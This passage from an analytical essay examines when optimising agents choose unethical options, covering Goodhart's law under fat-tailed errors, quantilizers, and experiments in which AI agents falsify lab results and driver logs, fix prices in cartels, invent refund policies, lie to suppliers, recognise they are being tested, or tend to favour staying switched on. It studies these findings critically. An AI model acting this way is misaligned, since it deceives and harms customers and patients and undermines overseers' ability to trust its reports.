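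*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that whether a harder search helps depends largely on the tail of the error. In an invented example, half the options are good and worth 1, and the other half are bad and worth 0. Each option's score is its worth plus an unrelated error. The table gives the percentage of high-scoring options that are good when the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1, exponential with an average of 1, or Pareto with an index of 3.

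| Score above | Normal error | Exponential error | Pareto error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any score | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

A good option scores above 100 if its error is above 99, whereas a bad one needs an error above 100. With a Pareto error, the good option is only (100/99)³, or about 1.03, times as likely to reach that score. Searching moderately hard therefore improves the choice, but searching much harder loses almost all of the improvement. With an exponential error, searching harder makes no difference beyond a certain point.

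El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a "benign" version for normally distributed errors. Among the very highest-scoring options, the score becomes less and less useful for identifying the best one, but the average value of the goal keeps rising.

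El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what he has already seen. The score used to judge the program's settings underestimated how addictive the content was. Across a wide range of settings, this score had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. But the highest-scoring of 100,000 settings gave a true satisfaction of only 986, while the best available setting gave 56,539. They caution that such a simple model isn't compelling evidence about real systems. The simulation does show how a score that looks reliable on ordinary options can fail badly on the option it ranks highest.

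### Why fat tails can help or hurt

In Beale and colleagues' analysis, fat tails in ordinary returns weaken the tilt towards unethical options, whereas in the Goodhart results the main danger is fat tails in the error. These findings are consistent because, in both cases, the part of the score with the fatter tail dominates the highest scores.

In Beale and colleagues' model, the top scorers rank highly mostly because of their fat-tailed ordinary returns, so the modest amount a Red option gains from the missing penalty hardly matters. The same thing happens in the Goodhart table, where fat-tailed errors mostly determine the top scorers and a good option's modest real advantage makes little difference.

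An owner therefore needs to know which part of the score the fat tail comes from. Suppose returns after penalties are normally distributed, but the penalties missing from the score follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 3 and a mean of half a standard deviation. In a search of a million options, a tenth of them Red, the largest missing penalty is typically about 17 standard deviations, while the best Green option scores about 5. The optimiser almost always picks a Red option, whose true return is little better than average.

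A company can't lose more than it owns, so the missing penalty is limited for its owner. Harm to other people isn't limited in this way, so the same search may be reasonably safe for the owner but very dangerous for everyone else.

These examples assume that the error is unrelated to the goal. That is doubtful for hidden harm, since an option that does more damage may have both a larger missing penalty and a lower true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption. If the goal and the error are both normal with an average of zero, the average goal among options scoring above a high value m is roughly:

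m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. If the goal varies more than the error, the result is always positive, so searching harder still helps. But if a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the formula gives −m/4, so the true goal falls as the score rises, even though neither the goal nor the error has a fat tail.

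A thinner tail isn't always safer either. In another of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the error has a fat tail and is largest when the goal is lowest. Searching harder drives the goal towards its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is thinner.

### How the search is carried out

Taking the best of n samples is a fairly mild form of search, because it multiplies the chance of picking from any given set of options by at most n. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) analyses rewards whose tails thin faster than any power law. The highest reward among n samples then grows no faster than a power of log n, which rules out the most severe Goodhart failures but not milder ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that over-optimising an imperfect reward causes trouble in both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

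Reinforcement learning can shift a model's behaviour much further. In a common method for language models, a reward model learns to predict human judgements, and training raises the predicted reward while penalising departures from the original model. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/w), where r is the answer's predicted reward and w is the weight on the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

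In the earlier example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the worst of three answers has a slightly higher reward than the other two, but the model gives it only 2% of the time before training. It gives the best answer 49% of the time and a middling answer, with a reward of 0.48 and an acceptability of 0.6, another 49%. The table shows how training changes the model's answers.

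| Weight on the penalty for change, w | Chance of the worst answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.001 | Nearly 100% | 0.40 |

At first, training mostly replaces the middling answer with the best one, but when w is very small, it replaces the best answer with the worst. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result, which it calls Goldilocks' law. An imperfect reward that would lead a very capable agent to catastrophe can still be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

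A penalty for moving away from the original model gives less protection when the error in the reward has a fat tail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policies then earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the original model and being no more useful. For example, if an answer's reward is a million too high, giving that answer once in every 100,000 responses raises the model's average reward by ten.

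Kwa and colleagues looked for such tails in two public reward models. The rewards looked roughly normal in most of their samples, and a search for extreme rewards found none that would cause this failure. To produce the highest-scoring text they found even 1% of the time, a model would have had to differ greatly from the original, and its average reward would have risen by less than 0.03. But they didn't search all possible text, and later reward models may have fatter tails.

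Thin tails also don't explain why training on imperfect rewards has lowered quality in other experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are related. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed, but the score contains errors only for options within one standard deviation of average quality. The highest scores then go to this middling group, so a very hard search never finds an excellent option. (They put the quality of the chosen option at the average in the limit. It should be one standard deviation above, because better options within the group still score higher.)

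*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI can't know in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm, so they need to limit it. It suggests stopping training early or restricting the size of the model. But a developer who can't tell where harm would start also can't tell whether a given limit stops short of it. The paper's claim that harm is a plausible default also depends on the tail of the error distribution, which they say nobody can measure.

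Many programs search by making small improvements from a single starting point, instead of comparing a random sample. The result depends partly on where they start. Suppose profits have ten peaks, the highest peak is Red, and a tenth of all starting points lead uphill to each peak. A complete search always finds the Red peak, but a single climb from a random start finds it 10% of the time. A program that makes 20 such climbs and keeps the best result finds it 88% of the time.

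A local search can also be more likely than a random one to choose an unethical option. Suppose profit rises by £3 for each unit of a surcharge based on names and by £1 for each unit of one based on mileage. A program that follows the steepest increase in profit will raise the name surcharge three times as fast as the mileage surcharge from its first step. If every ethical option has some small unethical change that would raise its score, as Beale and colleagues presume, such a program doesn't need to search a large space to find one.

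### Satisficers and quantilizers

A satisficer accepts any option that scores above a set standard. Suppose it takes the first acceptable option it finds. In the earlier example with normal returns and a Δ of 0.5, it picks a Red option 18% of the time if the standard is one standard deviation above the Green average, and 34% of the time if it is three above. The full optimiser picks one 41% of the time. A low standard can remove the tilt towards Red options. If Red options have only a spread advantage of 0.2 and the standard is one standard deviation below the average, the satisficer picks a Red option 9.5% of the time, slightly less than chance.

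Aiming only to meet a target, rather than exceed it, doesn't help if no ethical option meets it. In the clinical-trial test, the agent needed 50 patients and only 30 qualified. Even an agent that aimed for exactly 50 would have had no honest way to reach that number.

A quantilizer, an idea of the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, ranks the options by score and picks one at random from the top fraction, f. This raises the probability of any set of options by a factor of at most 1/f. If 1% of options are Red and f is 0.1, the worst case is that every Red option is in the top tenth. They would then make up a tenth of that group, so the chance of picking one can't exceed 10%. In general:

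chance of a Red choice ≤ η/f

This limit holds for any discount rate, any missing penalty and any tail. The actual chance may be much lower. With normally distributed returns and a Δ of 0.5, the quantilizer picks a Red option about 2% of the time, compared with 6% for an optimiser that chooses from 10,000 options. The limit also applies to average harm. If a random choice would cause £1 of harm on average, the quantilizer's choice causes at most £10 on average.

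Picking at random from the top tenth of options gives a worse score on average than picking the best one. If scores are normally distributed, the top tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 10,000 is typically almost 3.9 above. The limit is also uninformative if the Red share is as large as f, and the risk grows with repetition. An agent with a 10% chance of an unethical choice in each decision has an 88% chance of making at least one in 20 independent decisions, compared with 18% for an agent that picks at random from all options when 1% are Red.

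No single value of f is safe for every problem. For one case with a fat-tailed error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rule of thumb that we shouldn't select more narrowly than the top 49% if the score has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, or the top 14% if the correlation is 0.99. But in another of their examples, where the goal also has a fat tail, further selection became harmful only at about the top one in four million.

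Some tendencies don't depend on how good an agent is at optimising. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the earlier results on keeping options open to agents that aren't optimal. They show that the results depend on whether a decision procedure is retargetable, which roughly means that changing its objective can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to another. Maximisers, satisficers and quantilizers can all meet this condition. If more outcomes are available when an agent stays switched on than when it is switched off, a retargetable procedure will tend to favour staying on under most ways of scoring outcomes.

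This argument implies that weak optimisers favour whichever set of outcomes is larger. Red options are the smaller set in these examples, so the argument doesn't show that weak optimisers favour unethical options. A weak optimiser shares the bias towards Red options in Beale and colleagues' model only to the extent that it favours high-scoring options.

### Where the effect persists

The table summarises when an agent still picks unethical options more often than chance, starting from a score that would otherwise favour them.

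| Variation | Does the effect persist? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average penalty | Yes, but weaker | Penalties differ from one unethical option to another |
| Subtract an estimate of each penalty | Yes, unless the errors are small | Estimates are noisier for unethical options |
| Shrink the noisier estimates | No, and it may reverse | The owner knows which estimates are noisy, and by how much |
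| Filter out unethical options | Yes, but weaker | Some high-scoring unethical options get through |
| Seldonian algorithm | At most as often as the chosen error rate | The user has defined the harm, and present data reveal it |
| Absolute prohibition | Not for the acts it covers | The agent recognises the act, and the risk doesn't round to zero |
| Fat-tailed ordinary returns | Yes, but weaker | It disappears in very large searches if the missing penalty has an upper limit |
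| Fat-tailed missing penalties | Yes, and it may approach certainty | Ordinary returns have a thinner tail, and the search is large |
| Best of n samples | Yes, up to n times the original share | Stronger with more samples if returns are normal |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Stronger when the penalty for change is small, provided training finds the unethical option |
| Local search | It may be stronger or weaker | Depends on whether small unethical changes raise the score near the starting point |
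| Satisficer | Usually, but weaker | The standard is high; if only unethical options meet it, the agent always picks one |
| Quantilizer | Yes, up to η/f | The limit is useful only if the unethical share is well below f |

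## What experiments with AI agents and people show

Testing claim (a), that an optimiser picks unethical options more often than chance, requires a baseline, which can be a random choice from the same options or the same agent without the pressure to score well. Testing claim (b), that heavier discounting makes the problem worse, also requires varying how late the harm arrives or how much the agent discounts it. The pricing and MONA experiments varied the discount factor or the horizon. Short-sighted agents mostly behaved better, but price-fixing and multi-step tricks are wrongs that require patience. In other experiments, agents tried to score points, win customers, meet targets or make a profit, but the published accounts describe no change to the delay or the discounting. Those experiments therefore bear on (a) but not on (b). The most direct evidence on (b) comes from people.

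### Comparing agents with a random player

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventure games in which the player chooses what a character does next and earns points for achievements in the story. The researchers labelled the scenes for deception, harm to others and the pursuit of power, then compared each agent's record with that of a player who chose at random. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise points behaved less morally than the random player, did more harm to others and sought more power.

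This is close to measuring an unethical odds ratio above 1. But the games' writers decided which acts would earn points. If a writer likes stories in which treachery leads to the throne, treachery will score well, and an agent that maximises points will learn to be treacherous. The result confirms that an optimiser finds unethical options when they are rewarded, but it does not show that such options are rewarded outside the games.

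### Training a model on whichever message wins

The same kind of selection can act on a language model's writing. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. In the sales task, each model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 products. Twenty simulated customers with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred and discarded the other. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the reasons the customers gave.

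Each round samples two messages and picks the better one, and training then makes the winner's style permanent. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked messages about new products, candidates and stories for misconduct. The table gives the share of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
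| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the description of a watch case didn't include its material, and the trained model told customers it was silicone. In another, a news story reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the model's post gave the number as 80.

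Dividing the odds of misconduct after training by the odds before gives a ratio comparable to the unethical odds ratio, with the untrained model as the baseline. This ratio is between 1.1 and 1.4 for most of these behaviours, 3.0 for Qwen's disinformation in posts, and 0.7 for Llama's. These effects are small compared with the ratio of 59 in Beale and colleagues' simulation, as one would expect when the search here compares two options at a time instead of 10,000. It is also doubtful that populist rhetoric counts as misconduct, since many people would defend it.

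The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama trained without text feedback and the second from Llama trained with it. Without text feedback, deception rose by only 5.7%. The 6.3% is also a gain of 6.3 percentage points over an even split in head-to-head contests, rather than growth in sales. The abstract's election figures combine results from both models in the same way.

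One result doesn't fit this explanation well. After Qwen trained on winning pitches without text feedback, its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but it won hardly any more customers, so the extra falsehoods seem not to have helped. Perhaps further training on sales pitches makes a model misrepresent more often, whether or not the pitches won. A model trained on randomly chosen pitches would be a stricter baseline than the untrained one because it would separate the effect of selecting winning pitches from the effect of training.

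El and Zou also tested Llama's pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This is good evidence that success with simulated customers carries over to real ones. It doesn't show that the false claims persuaded people, because the trained pitches differed in many other ways.

A false claim about a product can break American consumer law, but nobody in the simulation sued or asked for a refund. The training signal gave later penalties a weight of zero, as in Beale and colleagues' model. An agent that discounted the future less would have learned the same thing, because nothing happened after the customer's choice.

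### Targets that honest work can't meet

The agent that overwrote 25 patients' lab results was taking one of 40 tests in ODCV-Bench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues. Each test has two versions. In the "mandated" version, the agent is ordered to reach a target, while in the "incentivized" version it only learns that reaching the target would be desirable. In a purchasing task, for example, the agent is told either to ensure that an order passes the budget audit or that a pass would be "great but not mandatory". The two versions otherwise have the same files, tools and rules.

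In the latest version of the paper, the share of runs with a deliberate violation varies across 12 models from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. In an earlier version, with an older set of models, it ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%. The latest results add up to 298 violations in 950 runs, or 31%. Four language models judged the runs, and at least three of them agreed on whether a run counted as a violation in 96.5% of cases, but no human checked their verdicts.

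Ordering the agent to succeed, rather than making the target merely desirable, raised the rate of rule-breaking only from 29% to 34%. These rates come from 473 cases in which the same model completed both versions of a test. The model broke the rules in both versions 109 times, only in the mandated version 50 times, and only in the incentivized version 30 times. GPT-5.5, however, broke the rules more often in the incentivized version.

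Both versions mention a target, however, so the comparison is between stronger and weaker pressure. Measuring how much of the misconduct the target causes would also require running each test without it. I'd expect very little misconduct in many of those runs, since an agent with no quota has no apparent reason to falsify lab results, but carelessness or a habit of making reports look tidy might cause a few violations.

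Two of the tests give the agent nearly the same choices. In each, the agent analyses experimental data, checks whether the results meet certain statistical thresholds, and writes a report. The models committed violations in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in 4.5% when it was for the renewal of a grant from the US National Science Foundation. A program that responded only to whether the results met the thresholds would have behaved much the same in both tests. Li and colleagues suggest that differences in perceived risk, accountability and the agent's role may matter. If perceived risk is the main reason, the models are estimating a penalty for fraud and taking it into account, which Beale and colleagues' optimiser can't do. Another possibility is that the models have just learned that grant reports are written carefully.

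A more capable agent doesn't reliably behave worse. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b committed a violation in ten runs where the smaller gpt-oss-20b behaved acceptably, and the reverse happened in four. The larger model tended to read its tools' source code and find settings it could exploit, while the smaller one ran the tools as provided and accepted the result. This is what one would expect if a wider search finds more unethical options. But the larger of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 models behaved worse in one run and better in 13, so training can evidently outweigh the effect of a wider search.

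Ignorance of the rules explains few of these violations, since the models later recognised 83% of them as unethical.

Much of the harm in these tests would come later. One agent falsified the logs of drivers' rest breaks, for example, and a tired driver might not crash until weeks afterwards. But each run ends within 50 steps, before anybody could be hurt or the agent penalised. The benchmark can't show whether an agent would have behaved better if the harm came sooner.

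### A year of running a vending machine

Longer simulations leave more time for consequences to appear. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes a study from April 2026 by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in business settings. They had 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-5.1, each run a simulated vending machine business for a year and try to maximise profit. The agents started with $500 and a few snacks and sodas, and had to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and deal with complaints. Soltes and Jung gave them no instructions about cutting corners.

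Agents refused refunds by claiming that defects were normal product variation or by inventing company policies. In some runs, four agents shared a market and could email one another, and they fixed prices. Three formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one member caught another undercutting the agreed price. The threat of such a breakup is also what keeps prices up in the example of the two shops. Soltes told the Gazette that the misconduct was deliberate, because the agents linked it to profit in their logged reasoning.

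The agents also refused refunds partly because the simulation charged them for the text they generated, so thinking about a request cost money. At first they weighed each request, but they ended up dismissing most of them, often without reading them. Soltes compares this to the short-sighted habits of people, but it needn't involve a discount rate. An agent that cares a great deal about losing customers next month may still neglect them if working out the loss costs more than the refund is worth. In that case, lowering the cost of thinking might help more than making the agent more patient.

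Andon Labs' tests give a few counts of how often agents misbehave, which a collection of incidents doesn't establish. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' internal business simulations. The model also lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from a competitor, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices.

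An earlier post, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), reported the opposite combination. Claude Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often than its predecessors and largely avoided their deceptive tactics, but it earned less. We'd expect this if unethical options earned more on average than ethical ones in the simulation. The evidence is weak, though, because Opus 4.8 differs from the other models in many ways besides its ethics. A better test would run one model with and without a ban on deception and compare the profits.

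Reports disagree on whether Claude Opus 5's record profit in a vending test was linked to misconduct. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes the record average balance of $11,182 to a competition in which the model fabricated supplier bids. TechFeed, summarising another report, attributes the same figure to five runs in which Opus 5 had no rivals. In the competitive round, it finished with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. If TechFeed is right, nothing Opus 5 did to its competitors can explain the record.

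The scoring also sets a time horizon. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that each run of the benchmark lasts one simulated year, and TechFeed adds that only the final bank balance counts. A boycott or lawsuit that began on day 366 would therefore not affect the agent's score, however patient the model was. In principle, researchers could use this to look for (b) without designing a new experiment. If agents respond to the horizon, they should treat customers worse in the last month than in the first, when losing customers could still reduce the final balance.

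### Agents that share a stock of fish

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a fishing simulation in which the harm from overfishing comes late. Five language-model agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and the fish they leave double, up to the 100-ton limit. The agents can discuss their plans between catches. If they leave almost nothing, the stock collapses and none of them can catch fish again.

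If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the 50 tons left grow back to 100, and the lake yields 600 tons over a year. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the third month's catch empties the lake, bringing the total to 160 tons. Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested failed to sustain the stock, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Current models are far more capable, so these rates may be out of date.

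Impatience is a poor explanation for the collapses. As long as the stock was below 50 tons, a sole owner who left one more ton in the lake would have two tons a month later. The owner would do better to leave it unless their discount factor was below 0.5 a month, which would be extremely impatient. But an agent that shares the lake equally with four others would get back only 0.4 tons. A selfish agent would therefore take the fish now even if it didn't discount at all, unless it expected the others to hold back in return.

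Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the models' inability to work out how their catches would affect the group in the long term. Prompting agents to consider what would happen if everybody did the same made them considerably better at preserving the stock. That kind of prompt corrects a forecast without changing the payoffs or the value of next month's fish. This is the remedy implied by Gabaix and Laibson's model for agents that only appear to discount the future. So although the harm was delayed, the experiment doesn't support (b), because agents that gave the future full weight could have destroyed the fish stock in the same way.

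### Optimising, obeying or playing a game

Critics can object that the prompts in some of these experiments invite misconduct. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes a vending test in which the model was told to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance, and it lied and cheated. *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* reports that models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels, with one agent proposing that everybody ask for a price of 63. Nobody had told them to collude, but the prompts had told them to maximise profit and described their role as pure execution. A human trader given those instructions might also conclude that the firm didn't want ethical concerns raised.

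The objection is fair for those two experiments, but it doesn't undermine the others. El and Zou told their models to be truthful, Soltes and Jung didn't encourage theirs to break rules, and Li and colleagues gave their agents explicit rules along with their targets. Real managers also tell people to do whatever it takes, so experiments that prompt agents this way are a reasonable guide to what happens under a reckless manager.

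A model may also realise that it is in a test. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that its vending business was a simulation. A model that believes its customers are imaginary may cheat them more readily than it would real people, but a model that recognises a safety test has a reason to behave better than usual. The measured violation rate could therefore be too high or too low, and its size doesn't indicate which. Experimenters could learn more by making simulations harder to recognise and checking whether the rate rises or falls.

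The most important objection is that the agents may be obeying rather than optimising. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people gave instructions to either a human or a machine agent, and the machines were far more likely to carry out fully unethical instructions. An agent like that might cheat when told to maximise profit because it treats the instruction as a request to cheat, without comparing what cheating and honesty would earn.

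An experimenter could distinguish optimising from obedience by keeping the instructions the same and varying how much the agent gains from cheating. An optimiser should cheat more often as the gain grows, whereas an obedient agent should respond mostly to changes in wording. The published results are mixed. The journal and grant tests count against simple score-maximising, because behaviour changed sharply with the setting even though the tasks were nearly identical. Simple obedience doesn't fit the small gap between mandated and incentivized targets either, since a direct order should have made more difference.

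In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues came closer to adjusting an objective. People told a human or an AI agent how strongly to put profit ahead of accuracy when reporting the results of die rolls, and false reports could cost a charity money. The same design could also vary when the charity would lose the money, which would test (b).

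Whether an agent cheats to obey or to optimise affects the remedy more than the amount of harm. If it cheats because it predicts that its owner would approve, telling it not to should work well. Köbis and colleagues found that task-specific prohibitions reduced compliance with unethical requests but usually didn't eliminate it. If the agent cheats because cheating scores best, the owner also needs to change the score or remove the opportunity.

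The scenarios are artificial, which limits how far the rates generalise. Li and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test and warn against treating its results as estimates of how often deployed agents misbehave. They chose situations in which cheating helps and enforcement has gaps. In terms of Beale and colleagues' model, the designers gave the Red options an advantage and observed whether agents took them. The experiments are reasonably good evidence that many agents do, but simulations can't show how often real work offers such an advantage.

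### Discounting and crime in people

Researchers can measure people's discount rates, though they can't set them, and then see who breaks the law. *Time discounting and criminal behavior* (Åkerlund, Golsteyn, Grönqvist and Lindahl, PNAS, 2016) used a 1960s survey that asked 13-year-olds in Stockholm whether they would rather have 900 kronor now or 9,000 in five years. Anyone who prefers the 900 is turning down a return of about 58% a year. The researchers then followed the children through 18 years of Swedish crime records.

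Thirteen-year-olds who preferred the money sooner were significantly more likely to offend later. The association was about a third as strong as the one between intelligence and crime, which is substantial for a single question asked at that age, though it leaves most of the variation in offending unexplained.

The children answered before nearly all of the offending took place, so a criminal record can't have caused their impatience. But something earlier may have caused both the impatience and the offending. A child whose parents often break promises has good reason to doubt that 9,000 kronor will arrive, and may be more likely to get into trouble for other reasons related to that home. A child from a poor family may need 900 kronor now. In either case, making the child more patient might not prevent any crime.

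The records also include only offences that the authorities learned of. If impatient offenders are more careless, they will be caught more often, and the link between impatience and wrongdoing will look stronger than it is. A financial adviser who spends ten years winning a client's trust before embezzling would probably have chosen the 9,000 kronor, and if he is never caught, he will appear in the records as law-abiding. The study is therefore better evidence about theft and violence than about patient fraud.

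Evidence on how offenders respond to punishment bears more directly on the mechanism in (b). *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence*, a 2016 working paper by Mastrobuoni and Rivers, uses a mass pardon that Italy granted in 2006. The pardon released prisoners who had up to three years left to serve. Those who committed another serious crime within five years had to serve the remaining time as well as the new sentence. Two people convicted of the same offence and released on the same day could therefore face different penalties for reoffending, simply because one had started the original sentence earlier.

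A longer threatened prison sentence should deter people more, but if they discount the future, an extra month should deter them less when it comes at the end of a long sentence than at the end of a short one. Mastrobuoni and Rivers used differences in reoffending between people facing shorter and longer threatened sentences to estimate an average discount factor of 0.74 a year, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 35% a year, compounded yearly. The discount factor varied by age, education, nationality and type of crime.

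With that discount factor, the first five years of a 20-year sentence carry 78% of its weight, compared with 35% if people discounted at 5%. Delaying a sentence by one year removes about a quarter of its weight. An optimiser with the same discount factor would count only 5% of a penalty ten years away. In the earlier search of 10,000 options, it would pick a Red option about 39% of the time, nearly as often as an optimiser that ignored the penalty.

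Differences in upbringing are much less likely to distort the Italian comparison than the Swedish one, because the date on which somebody began a sentence is close to random. But the Italian estimate still assumes that distant months deter people less because people discount the future. Even perfectly patient people might be deterred less by later months if they expected to get used to prison or to be released early. The sample also consists of people whom the threat of prison had already failed to deter once, so they may be less patient than people who never offended.

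Neither study measures how much offenders care about later harm to their victims. The discount factor of 0.74 applies to their own time in prison. Someone who heavily discounts future prison time might give no weight to a stranger's injury, whether it happens today or in ten years.
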